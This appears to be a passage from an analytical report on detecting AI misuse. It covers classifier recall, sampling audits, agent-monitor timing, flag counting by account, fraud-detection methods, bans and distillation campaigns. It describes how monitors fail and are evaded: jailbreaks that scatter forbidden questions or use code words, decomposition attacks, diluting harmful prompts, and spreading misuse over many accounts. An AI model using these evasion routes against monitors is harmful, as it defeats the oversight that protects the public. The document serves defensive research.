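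The second stage can't recover what the first stage missed. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, points out that the stronger classifier runs only on traffic that the low-compute first classifier flags. If the first stage misses 30% of harmful conversations, the cascade's recall can't exceed 70%.

### Labels only for what was flagged

If the reviewers had time to read the entire queue of 104,450 conversations, they would find 4,500 harmful ones and know the classifier's precision exactly, but they would learn nothing about its recall. The queue would look the same whether the classifier had missed 500 harmful conversations or 50,000. Recall calculated from the reviewers' labels would always be 100%, because the classifier had flagged every harmful conversation they knew about.

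Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In medicine it is known as verification bias, and it arises when doctors give a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients whose screening test was positive. They never find many of the cases that screening missed, so the screening test appears to catch more disease than it does.

Retraining the classifier on labels from the queue can make the problem worse, because those labels teach it to separate harmful from harmless conversations only among those it already flags. A kind of misuse that it scores as harmless never enters the queue, so reviewers never label it and the next version is likely to miss it too. Anthropic discovered only by examining a random sample that its classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

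Test sets can miss the same cases that classifiers miss. OpenAI built some of its cybersecurity tests for GPT-5.4 from real conversations, chosen partly because classifiers had flagged them. Flagged conversations give developers difficult cases to work on, but a test set made only of them would leave out whatever the classifiers overlook. OpenAI warns that the results do not represent ordinary use.

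### Checking the unflagged traffic

To estimate recall, the imaginary provider's reviewers have to sample the roughly 9.9 million conversations a week that the classifier did not flag. Suppose they read 2,000 of them and find no harmful ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.15% of the unflagged conversations could still be harmful, or about 14,800. The classifier caught 4,500, so the reviewers can conclude only that its recall is above about 23%.

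The classifier missed only 500 harmful conversations, and a sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. That sample is too small to distinguish a good classifier from a bad one. To show that recall is above 80%, reviewers would have to read about 26,400 unflagged conversations without finding a harmful one. Even with the true recall at 90%, a sample of that size has only about a 26% chance of containing none.

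Reviewers can also estimate recall from an estimate of total prevalence, but any uncertainty in that estimate carries over to recall. If they find five harmful conversations in a random sample of 10,000, the 95% interval for the weekly total runs from about 1,600 to 11,700. The classifier's 4,500 could then be anywhere from 38% to 100% of the total.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose stratified sampling to reduce the work. It has five steps:

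1. A second classifier scores the unflagged items.
2. Auditors sort the items by score and divide them into groups of equal size.
3. People label a small pilot sample from each group.
4. Auditors assign the remaining labels in proportion to N_h × σ_h, where N_h is the number of items in group h and σ_h is the standard deviation of the labels in its pilot sample. Groups in which nearly everything is harmless therefore need few labels.
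5. Auditors average the groups' harmful shares, weighting each by the group's size.

People decide whether each sampled item is harmful, so a poor scoring classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate. (Using the scores themselves as sampling weights takes the same idea further.)

Wei and colleagues tested the method on 1.7 million comments from news websites, of which 5.9% were toxic. They built a crude filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords. It removed 57,000 comments, 58% of them toxic, but caught only 33% of all the toxic comments. The best form of stratified sampling needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling to estimate the toxic share of the remaining comments to within 20%. That precision placed the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

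Wei and colleagues then applied the method to personal attacks on six Reddit forums. On r/politics, moderators had removed 0.77% of comments, but an estimated 7% of those still visible were personal attacks, so the moderators' recall was at most about 10%. On r/legaladvice it was at most about 84%. These are upper limits because they counted every removal as a correctly identified attack, as they couldn't see why moderators had removed comments. Stratified sampling reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, depending on the forum.

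AI misuse is much rarer than rudeness on Reddit, so the reduction in reviews may not be enough. At the imaginary provider, about one unflagged conversation in 20,000 is harmful. A simple random sample would need about 1.9 million reviews to estimate that share to within 20%, and halving the number of reviews would still leave almost two years of work.

Stratification helps most with harmful conversations that score just below the threshold. Suppose 400 of the 500 missed conversations are among the 100,000 in that range. Reviewers who read a random 10,000 of those would find about 40 harmful ones, enough to estimate the total in that range to within about 30%. The other 100 are spread over 9.8 million low-scoring conversations. If reviewers sampled another 10,000 from these and found nothing, as they probably would, as many as 2,900 harmful conversations could still be among them. Most of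 the remaining uncertainty would be about misuse that the classifier doesn't recognise at all.

### "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act

Article 15(1)(e) of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The Act is aimed mainly at social media platforms, but Anthropic also publishes a transparency report under it.

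Literally, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, which makes it a poor measure of a classifier when violations are rare. The keyword filter that missed two-thirds of toxic comments was almost 95% accurate. A filter that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate, since 94% of the comments were harmless. At the imaginary provider, the classifier with 90% recall is 99.0% accurate, and one that flags nothing is 99.95% accurate.

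Wei and colleagues argue that the law should be read as requiring precision and recall. Their argument starts from the rights the Act has to balance. A false positive restricts someone's freedom of expression, and a false negative leaves discriminatory or otherwise illegal content in place. Precision and recall measure these two failures separately, while a single accuracy figure can hide both. They also cite guidelines behind the EU's AI Act, according to which accuracy may not be the best measure for every application.

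This is an academic proposal, not settled law. When it was written, the European Commission's draft reporting template required only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". A platform would also have to decide whether to measure illegal content or breaches of its own rules, and whether to count all visible content or only what users had reported. These choices could change the recall figure substantially, so companies' figures would be hard to compare unless regulators specified which options to use.

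The cost of measuring recall raises a legal problem too. The EU also protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a duty that required millions of manual reviews might be disproportionate. Wei and colleagues present stratified sampling partly as an answer to this objection. It is a good answer for common violations such as personal attacks, but less convincing for harms that occur at most once in 20,000 conversations.

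### How well current classifiers perform

Kramár and colleagues published error rates for several kinds of traffic. The table compares their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

| Kind of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short questions about cybersecurity | wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
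| Harmless longer conversations about cybersecurity | wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short hacking requests | missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Hacking requests that build up over several turns | missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Hacking requests that an AI hid in a story | missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

On ordinary prompts and short attacks, the probe performs much like the classifier in the running example. Its two error rates on these inputs would give the imaginary provider about 70,000 false alarms a week and a precision of 6%. The probe does much worse when attackers disguise their requests. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

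Anthropic's results come mainly from red-teaming, in which people try to break the system. Its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill*. Red-teamers later found two ways around those classifiers. One was to scatter a forbidden question through a harmless text, such as a computer program, and ask the model to reassemble the question. The other was to have the model answer in code words, such as food flavourings for chemicals. The newer system checks each answer together with the prompt, which makes both tricks easier to spot.

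Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the newer system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. Cunningham and colleagues define a serious weakness as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The rate of discovery fell by almost three-quarters, but a single discovery is weak evidence of improvement. If the new system had been no better than the old one, red-teamers would have had about a 12% chance of finding one weakness or none.

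Neither these results nor the 0.05% flag rate gives the system's recall on real traffic. A classifier that flags 0.05% of queries could be catching nearly all the dangerous ones or hardly any. The flag rate does limit false alarms, since it means that at most about one harmless query in 2,000 was refused. Red-teaming shows how hard the system is to beat deliberately, which is more useful than average recall when the concern is a determined attacker. It is less informative about forms of misuse that the red-teamers were not asked to attempt.

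### Flagging at the right moment

Most tests measure whether a monitor flags a harmful conversation at all. When a model works as an agent, timing matters too, because nobody can recall stolen data once the agent has sent it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested timing in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. Some contain decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. These attacks used three to thirteen requests per goal, with a median of seven.

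For each harmful transcript, Pramod and colleagues marked a "harm window". It starts when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and ends with the action that achieves the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag counts as well timed only if it comes between messages 25 and 68.

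Most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of the decomposition attacks when their thresholds allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts. But their first flag fell inside the harm window in only 14% to 50% of cases. One monitor that read the whole conversation flagged 96% of attacks, but its first flag fell inside the window in 17%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early.

An early flag is no problem if it only queues the conversation for review, and it may even give reviewers more time. If it stops the agent automatically, the provider interrupts users before there is clear evidence of harm. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps, while in one case nothing harmful had yet appeared. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the share counted as well timed by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors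 shown, so some of the failures were only slightly early.

Most of the models tested as monitors also flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Reviewers would then spend time on conversations where the model gave no harmful help, although the refused request might still be a useful warning about the user.

The 10% allowance for false alarms is far too high for a large provider. At the imaginary provider, it would mean about a million false alarms a week and a precision of less than 0.5%, even with 95% recall. The transcripts are also synthetic. One AI model wrote all of the agents' replies, and AI raters decided when the harm window opened. When a different model repeated the rating on 40 transcripts, the two ratings picked exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time.

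### The case for classifiers

A real-time classifier can check every exchange and block an answer before the user sees it. No other monitoring method is fast enough for severe harms that a classifier can recognise. A random sample will almost certainly miss someone who needs only one answer about a pathogen, and that person may have no account history to review. Hacking can also happen too quickly for a weekly review to stop it. In one test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and wrote a working attack within 12 hours.

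Low precision also does less damage when the provider only blocks an answer. If the imaginary provider's classifier blocked an answer in one of every 2,000 conversations, that would be about 5,000 conversations a week, and nobody would have to read them. Even if nearly all of these were false alarms, each would deprive a user of only one answer, whereas the same precision would be unacceptable for banning accounts.

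Classifiers wrongly flag some kinds of legitimate work more often than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that Anthropic's first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% of those from an expert-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. OpenAI has a similar problem with security researchers, whose legitimate work resembles an attack, and it offers vetted users wider access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

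The argument for classifiers is much weaker when each conversation looks innocent on its own, as in the recruitment fraud, or when nobody has described the harm well enough to train a classifier on it. A persistent attacker may also eventually get past even a good classifier. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in Anthropic's newer system, and finding it took 30 hours of attempts. Someone who tried that hard on a live service would probably trigger many flags first, so a provider that counted flags by account could notice the attacker before an attempt succeeded.

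## Detecting misuse at the level of the account

A classifier is much more useful for finding misusers if the provider counts its flags per account. At the imaginary provider, only 4.3% of flagged conversations are harmful, so one flag is weak evidence against a user. But a misuser who has 50 harmful conversations a week can be flagged up to 50 times for them, while an ordinary account rarely accumulates many false alarms. Counting flags works better when the harm is concentrated in a few accounts, because each of them has more harmful conversations for the classifier to flag.

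### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose the provider uses the same classifier, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and investigates every account that collects at least five flags in a week. Each misuser collects about 45. An honest user with ten conversations would need false alarms on half of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least k false alarms in n harmless conversations is

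P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) × f^j × (1 − f)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

where f is the false positive rate and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j conversations out of n. For ten conversations and five flags, this is about 2 in 100 million. If every honest account had ten conversations a week, the provider would wrongly investigate about one account a year. It would find all 100 misusers in the first week, whereas reviewers checking the same flags one conversation at a time would face about 100,000 false alarms.

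A fixed threshold works badly for busy accounts. A harmless account with 500 conversations gets five false alarms a week on average and has a 56% chance of reaching the threshold. If 10,000 of the million accounts were this busy, the provider would flag about 5,600 of them every week, and fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts would belong to misusers.

The provider can fix this by raising the threshold for more active accounts. An account with 500 harmless conversations a week would get 20 or more flags by chance less than once in a million weeks. A misuser who hid 50 harmful conversations among 450 harmless ones would still get about 50 flags.

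Bayes' rule offers a more flexible way to combine the evidence. A US Treasury system for detecting money laundering used it, according to Bolton and Hand's *Statistical Fraud Detection* (2002), a review of the field. Each new conversation multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a misuser by

chance of this result for a misuser / chance of this result for an honest user

If half of a misuser's conversations are harmful, the classifier flags 45.5% of all of that user's conversations, compared with 1% of an honest user's. One account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, so the odds that a given account does start at 1 to 9,999. Each flagged conversation multiplies those odds by 45.5, and each unflagged one multiplies them by 0.55. For an account with ten conversations, the odds are about 1 to 7 with three flags, 12 to 1 with four, and almost 1,000 to 1 with five.

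### When errors repeat

These calculations assume that a classifier's errors are independent from one conversation to the next. But users return to the same subjects, so a classifier that misjudges someone once will probably do so again. If it wrongly flags half of a crime novelist's conversations because they describe poisonings, and the novelist has ten conversations a week, the chance of reaching five flags in a given week is 62%.

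Security researchers have a similar problem. The probe that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini flagged 11.5% of harmless longer conversations about cybersecurity. At that rate, a researcher with ten conversations a week would reach five flags in about 0.3% of weeks, which is more than 100,000 times the chance for an ordinary user. With 30 conversations a week, the chance would be 26%.

A shared company account can hide a misuser as well as attract false suspicion. Suppose a company's staff and customers have 50,000 conversations a week through one account. The classifier would wrongly flag about 500 of them, and one person's 50 harmful conversations would add about 45 flags. The total would be only two standard deviations above the average, so the provider could easily mistake the increase for chance. If the provider suspended the account, thousands of innocent people would lose access.

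A classifier can also miss the same users repeatedly. With a recall of 90%, it might catch nine-tenths of each misuser's harmful conversations, or it might catch everything from 90 misusers and nothing from another ten who have found a wording it doesn't recognise. In the second case, counting flags for longer would never expose those ten.

Five flags for the same reason are much weaker evidence of misuse than five independent ones. A reviewer who reads the flagged conversations together can often tell a novelist from someone misusing the model, since a novelist's requests will share characters and a plot.

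### Methods from fraud detection

Banks and telephone companies had to find rare offenders in huge volumes of traffic long before AI providers did. Bolton and Hand cite an estimate that about one card transaction in 1,200 was fraudulent, and that four in 10,000 active accounts were fraudulent each month. The usual approach is to give every account a suspicion score, update it as new activity arrives, and investigate the accounts with the highest or fastest-rising scores. Methods differ in what they compare an account's behaviour with.

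Rate checks, often called velocity checks in the payments industry, count events over a short period. *SR-Fraud* (2026), which describes an AI system for reviewing payments, counts a customer's transactions in the last 10 and 30 minutes and calculates the shortest and median gaps between them. Rate checks work because many offenders act fast. A card thief typically spends as much as possible before the bank stops the card, and an AI agent running an attack can be conspicuously fast. The spying operation GTG-1002 sent Claude thousands of requests, often several per second, according to the Anthropic report that Lee (2026) quotes in *Inference-Layer Security*.

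But ordinary software can be just as fast, and patient offenders can stay below any limit they know about. When the United States required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, launderers split their money into smaller deposits. Banks can counter this by adding up an account's deposits over a day, and an AI provider can likewise add up an account's risk scores over days or weeks.

Comparing an account with its own past is most useful for detecting theft. Bolton and Hand report that many customers' cumulative card spending rises in a nearly straight line, so a sudden change in slope deserves attention. Some people use one card only for petrol, so a jewellery purchase on that card would be unusual. For an AI provider, the equivalent might be an API key that has only been used to translate product descriptions and is suddenly used to scan networks.

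This comparison doesn't help when the offender opened the account, because there is no honest history to compare with. The profile also has to follow gradual changes in a customer's habits, but if it adapts too quickly, an intruder's behaviour soon counts as normal. Offenders can also create a misleading history. In the campaigns that Lee simulated, accounts sent innocent traffic before they began copying the model's knowledge.

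Comparing a new account with similar accounts partly makes up for its lack of history. First-time card users usually spend cautiously, whereas people transferring a debt from another card often don't, so the same spending can be suspicious for one group and normal for the other. *PersonaAgent* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a modern version of this comparison at Visa. The researchers left four existing fraud detectors unchanged and gave them weekly summaries of each card's past year of spending and of activity across groups of similar merchants and locations. A merchant with no history gets its group's figures.

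In live use, the summaries improved Visa's main business metric by between 8.93% and 14.24%, depending on the detector. Visa keeps the definition of that metric secret, so outsiders can't translate the gain into a number of frauds caught. The area under the precision–recall curve, a standard measure that averages precision over all levels of recall, rose by between 0.65% and 6.58%.

Shared devices, payment cards or contacts can link an account to known offenders. Telephone companies noticed that a fraudster whose line they had cut off often called the same numbers from a new line. Bourla (2026), in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, tested device links on real online payments. The main model caught 28% of fraudulent transactions while wrongly flagging 0.167% of legitimate ones. Bourla then added a count of earlier transactions from each device that had turned out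 to be fraudulent.

This raised the number of transactions caught from 157 to 170, out of 300 made by organised fraud rings, with almost no increase in false alarms. The gain was small largely because links can only be traced from a confirmed offence. In a simulation where banks confirmed fraud a day after it happened and shared what they knew, 78% of ring transactions still took place before any bank had confirmed the ring.

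AI providers will have even more trouble confirming misuse. Card fraud is discovered fairly early because cardholders notice charges they didn't make, while money laundering can take years to prove. Most AI misuse is more like laundering, since someone deceived by a phishing email rarely knows which model wrote it.

In Lee's simulation, a detector scored 0.993 out of 1 for the area under the precision–recall curve when measured against the truth, but only 0.313 when measured against the late, incomplete and sometimes wrong labels that a safety team would have. A provider that trusted its own labels could therefore reject a good detector. Investigators in the simulation eventually labelled only 10% of the sessions that copied the model's knowledge, typically after about 90 days. The 0.993 score does not predict performance on real traffic, because Lee simplified the simulated offenders' behaviour.

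### Unusual and harmful

Most of these methods detect anomalies, meaning behaviour that is unusual for the account or its group, rather than misuse itself. Bolton and Hand warn that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud. It can show that an account is unusual or resembles past offenders, but an investigator then has to find out why.

An account can easily be unusual without being harmful. A rate check and a comparison with past behaviour would both flag a student who suddenly sends hundreds of messages the night before a deadline. Harmful accounts can also look ordinary, as in the recruitment fraud.

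Lee illustrates the overlap by simulating an honest power user and an account that is copying a model's knowledge to train a competitor. The copier has about four sessions a day with 33 requests each, and the power user about five with 25 each. Their requests look equally safe. The copier differs mainly in its more regular timing, more uniform phrasing and wider spread of topics. Lee chose these values as plausible settings rather than measuring them, but they show why volume alone is a poor guide to misuse.

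Computer security specialists use "misuse detection" more narrowly, to mean searching for known attack patterns. This tends to be more precise than anomaly detection but misses new kinds of attack. Bolton and Hand cite some researchers who wanted to concentrate on new attacks and others who pointed out that a few known methods accounted for most break-ins. A provider can reasonably use anomalies to choose which accounts to examine, but it should have evidence of harm before it suspends anyone.

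### Tests on language models

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tests whether misuse that is not apparent in any single prompt can be detected from a user's history. Its benchmark uses biology and cybersecurity questions that weak models get wrong and well-guarded models refuse. It simulates decomposition attacks, in which a weak model splits each question into parts, sends them to a strong model and combines the answers. GPT-5 correctly answered about 1% of the 50 biology questions when asked directly, while the attacker got about half of them right by splitting them up.

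Classifiers that judged one prompt at a time did poorly on the parts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, ranked a harmful part above a harmless prompt only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to 76%.

Brown and colleagues then built a defence that scores every prompt and gives each user's 30 most suspicious ones to a model, which decides whether the user is harmful. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the share of correct rankings rose from 71% to 86%. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 76% to 79%, so the benefit depended heavily on how well the judge could reason about the prompts together.

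Even 86% is too low for automatic suspension when one account in 10,000 is harmful. The defence also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's queries to one user, which may not hold when offenders use many accounts.

Attackers could also weaken it by diluting their harmful prompts with harmless ones. A simple calculation shows why dilution works against any method that adds up scores. Suppose harmful prompts score one standard deviation higher than harmless ones on average, which gives a correct ranking about 76% of the time if the scores follow a bell curve. If h of an account's n prompts are harmful, they raise its total score by h, while the random variation in the total is about √n. The account therefore stands out by

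h / √n standard deviations

Fifty harmful prompts on their own stand out by about seven standard deviations, but the same 50 among 5,000 stand out by only 0.7. Keeping only the 30 most suspicious prompts reduces this problem, but as the number of harmless prompts grows, more of them score highly by chance and end up among the 30. In the benchmark, diluting harmful prompts with harmless ones still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier tested.

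*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tries to avoid dilution by recording what each user has obtained from the model. Experts first list the components of known attacks, such as a form that captures passwords or code that sends email. A model then checks each session for these components and adds any it finds to the user's list. Harmless sessions can't remove anything from the list, and repeated requests add nothing new. The system flags the user once the list contains a set share of any one attack's components.

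On 336 test scenarios, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0% with nearly the same precision. A defence that kept the 20 most suspicious messages, much like the one in the covert-misuse benchmark, caught 72.0% but was easier to overwhelm. On a separate sample, its recall fell from 59% to 43% when the attacker repeated one session's messages 25 times, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

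Magnet can recognise only attacks that experts have already broken into components, and the test attackers kept to one account. A list that never shrinks could also lead to false alarms about long-standing customers, because an honest web developer will eventually ask for both login forms and code that sends email.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months. The figures below come from the July 2026, January 2026 and August 2025 editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* and from an earlier page, *Platform Security* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

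| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. The number of bans is a poor measure of misuse, because Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts from unsupported countries and for breaking its terms of service. It doesn't report how many bans were for each reason, so any of them could account for the increase.

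Anthropic reversed only 0.4% of the bans it made in that period, but more than 0.4% may have been mistaken, because about 96.5% of the banned users never appealed. Some of those users were surely guilty, but others may have missed the notice, doubted that anyone would listen, or opened another account instead. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken, rather than just the 42,000 that Anthropic reversed. That estimate is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but it also leaves out valid appeals that were rejected.

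Independent reviewers could get a much better estimate of the share of bans that are mistaken by re-examining 1,000 bans chosen at random, whether or not the users had appealed. If 10% were mistaken, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

### The cost of wrongful suspension

Someone whose account is closed by mistake can lose their livelihood. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception in March 2026 and rejected her appeal a week later, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). Meta also deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over her accounts, so even if the material was there, Meta accused the wrong person.

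More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said its older tools had made the five bans reporters asked about. The comparison doesn't show how many mistakes the new tools make, and a lower error rate can still produce more wrongful bans if the company judges more accounts.

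How sure a provider should be before suspending an account depends on the cost of each kind of error. If a wrongful suspension costs w times as much as leaving a misuser active, suspension is worthwhile only when the chance that the account belongs to a misuser exceeds

w / (1 + w)

Bourla sets w, the weight of a wrongly declined payment relative to a missed fraud, at 13. The figure comes from an industry benchmark and is high because a wrongly rejected customer may never return. With this weight, a payment is worth flagging only if the chance of fraud is above 93%. Bourla's model had a precision of 86% at its normal setting, so by this measure it did more harm than flagging nothing. When a user may be building a biological weapon, w would be far below 1, so a provider could justify restricting the account on much weaker evidence.

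Providers can also respond in stages. Bolton and Hand recommend investigating the most suspicious accounts intensively and watching those with lower suspicion scores more closely than usual, which costs less than an investigation. OpenAI's range of responses to hacking flags follows the same principle. A provider can also limit the damage of a mistaken ban. Anthropic lets people whose personal accounts it has banned for misuse log in to export their data, whereas Meta told Hanson it would permanently delete hers.

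Providers also have a commercial reason to suspend too few accounts. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Heavy misusers may also spend heavily, so the accounts that are easiest to detect can be among the most expensive to suspend.

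### Identity checks

A ban achieves little if the same person can immediately open another account. Identity checks make this harder and give the provider a longer history to judge. They also let the provider give vetted users more freedom, as OpenAI does for security researchers. Lee assumes that payment, identity and regional checks keep malicious accounts to at most a few per cent of the total, but offers no measurements to support this.

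Identity checks can fail when offenders use false documents or take over a verified person's account. Banks may not suspect application fraud, in which someone uses false details to get a card, until repayments are overdue. Identity checks also discourage people with good reasons for anonymity, and the provider has to protect the documents it collects.

Some rules require information that a provider doesn't normally have. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide, as Stanciuc reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026). To bar only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality, which a payment card or phone number doesn't prove.

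### New accounts and single requests

Counting flags by account works poorly against misusers who have few harmful conversations. Someone who needs only three conversations can never reach a threshold of five flags. Even a persistent misuser has had five or six harmful conversations, on average, by the time the fifth flag appears. That delay may be acceptable for spam, but not when the first answer helps someone make a poison. For the most severe harms, one flag should be enough to start a review, whatever the account's history.

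New accounts pose the same problem because they have no history. The fraud detector in *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) examines an account's last ten events and fills in zeros if there are fewer. It also uses the account's age, so it can learn that a short history is itself informative. But most new customers are honest, so treating them all as suspects would burden many honest people in order to catch a few dishonest ones.

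The imaginary provider could lower its threshold to two flags during an account's first ten conversations. If the classifier's errors were independent, someone with three harmful conversations among those ten would have a 97% chance of reaching the threshold. About 0.4% of honest newcomers would also reach it, or roughly 430 people for every 100,000 new accounts.

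## Misuse spread over many accounts

Counting flags by account fails when one actor spreads misuse across many accounts. Suppose a misuser at the imaginary provider divides the week's 50 harmful conversations among 50 accounts, each of which also has nine harmless conversations. Each account would collect about one flag and have about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the threshold of five. About 91,000 legitimate accounts also get exactly one flag a week by chance, so the misuser's accounts would not stand out.

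The evidence still exists, but no single account contains enough of it. Together, the 50 accounts would have about 50 flags in 500 conversations, whereas 500 harmless conversations would get about five. A provider would notice this difference at once if it knew the accounts belonged together, but otherwise it would record 50 minor offenders.

### Distillation campaigns

The largest published examples are distillation campaigns. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude.

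Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies, which together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax alone sent nearly four-fifths of the traffic, but the average across all the accounts was only about 700 exchanges. If every account had sent the same number of exchanges, the top 1% of accounts would have sent 1% of the traffic, and a Lorenz curve drawn by account would have shown no concentration.

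A later campaign, attributed to a single company, used about as many accounts. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of running almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September threat report gave figures for several other campaigns and for Alibaba's peak. The last column of this table is calculated from the published totals.

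| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 850 |
| Alibaba, April–June 2026 | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |

A simple rate check might flag an account with 850 exchanges a day, but at six a day, Moonshot's accounts would individually have looked like ordinary use.

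These attributions come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. The US government has made similar accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and two others, but not Xiaomi.

Distillation is also unusual because a single answer typically does no harm. Anthropic's announcement gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any business user might write that, and a classifier that scored it as harmless would be correct. The prompt becomes evidence of distillation only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Grading each conversation by severity would therefore miss the harm.

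### Linking accounts to an actor

Providers usually start by linking accounts the way banks do, through signs such as shared devices, network addresses and payment methods. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's accounts also acted together, moving nearly half of their traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

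Other companies can help a provider link accounts that it could not link from its own data. Anthropic confirmed some of its attributions with industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators (services that pass requests on to many companies' models) compare their records.

Links between accounts can also group unrelated people together. Many distillation campaigns buy access from resellers, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that also carried unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic says that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider would overstate how concentrated the misuse was if it treated every account on a shared network as one actor, and understate it if it ignored the network. It therefore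 needs to record who controls an account separately from whose requests the account carries.

Finding the organisation behind the accounts matters for enforcement too. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together.

Similar content can link accounts even when their devices and payments don't match. Alibaba's software added the same prompt to every request. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio found many accounts using an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic does not generally ban people for a single violation of that kind, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it also found several schemes whose wording varied too much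 for text matching to detect.

Research on distillation has been slow to consider attacks spread over many accounts. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), two well-known detectors, PRADA and SEAT, assume that an attacker runs the whole operation from one account and that honest accounts play no part in it.

### A monitor that compares accounts in real time

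Periodically grouping all stored conversations, as Clio does, is too slow to stop a hacking campaign in progress. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor that updates its groups with each new request. (Brown also led the work on the covert-misuse benchmark.) It has five steps:

1. A small language model reads the request and its context and scores how suspicious they are, from 0 to 1.
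2. A second model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
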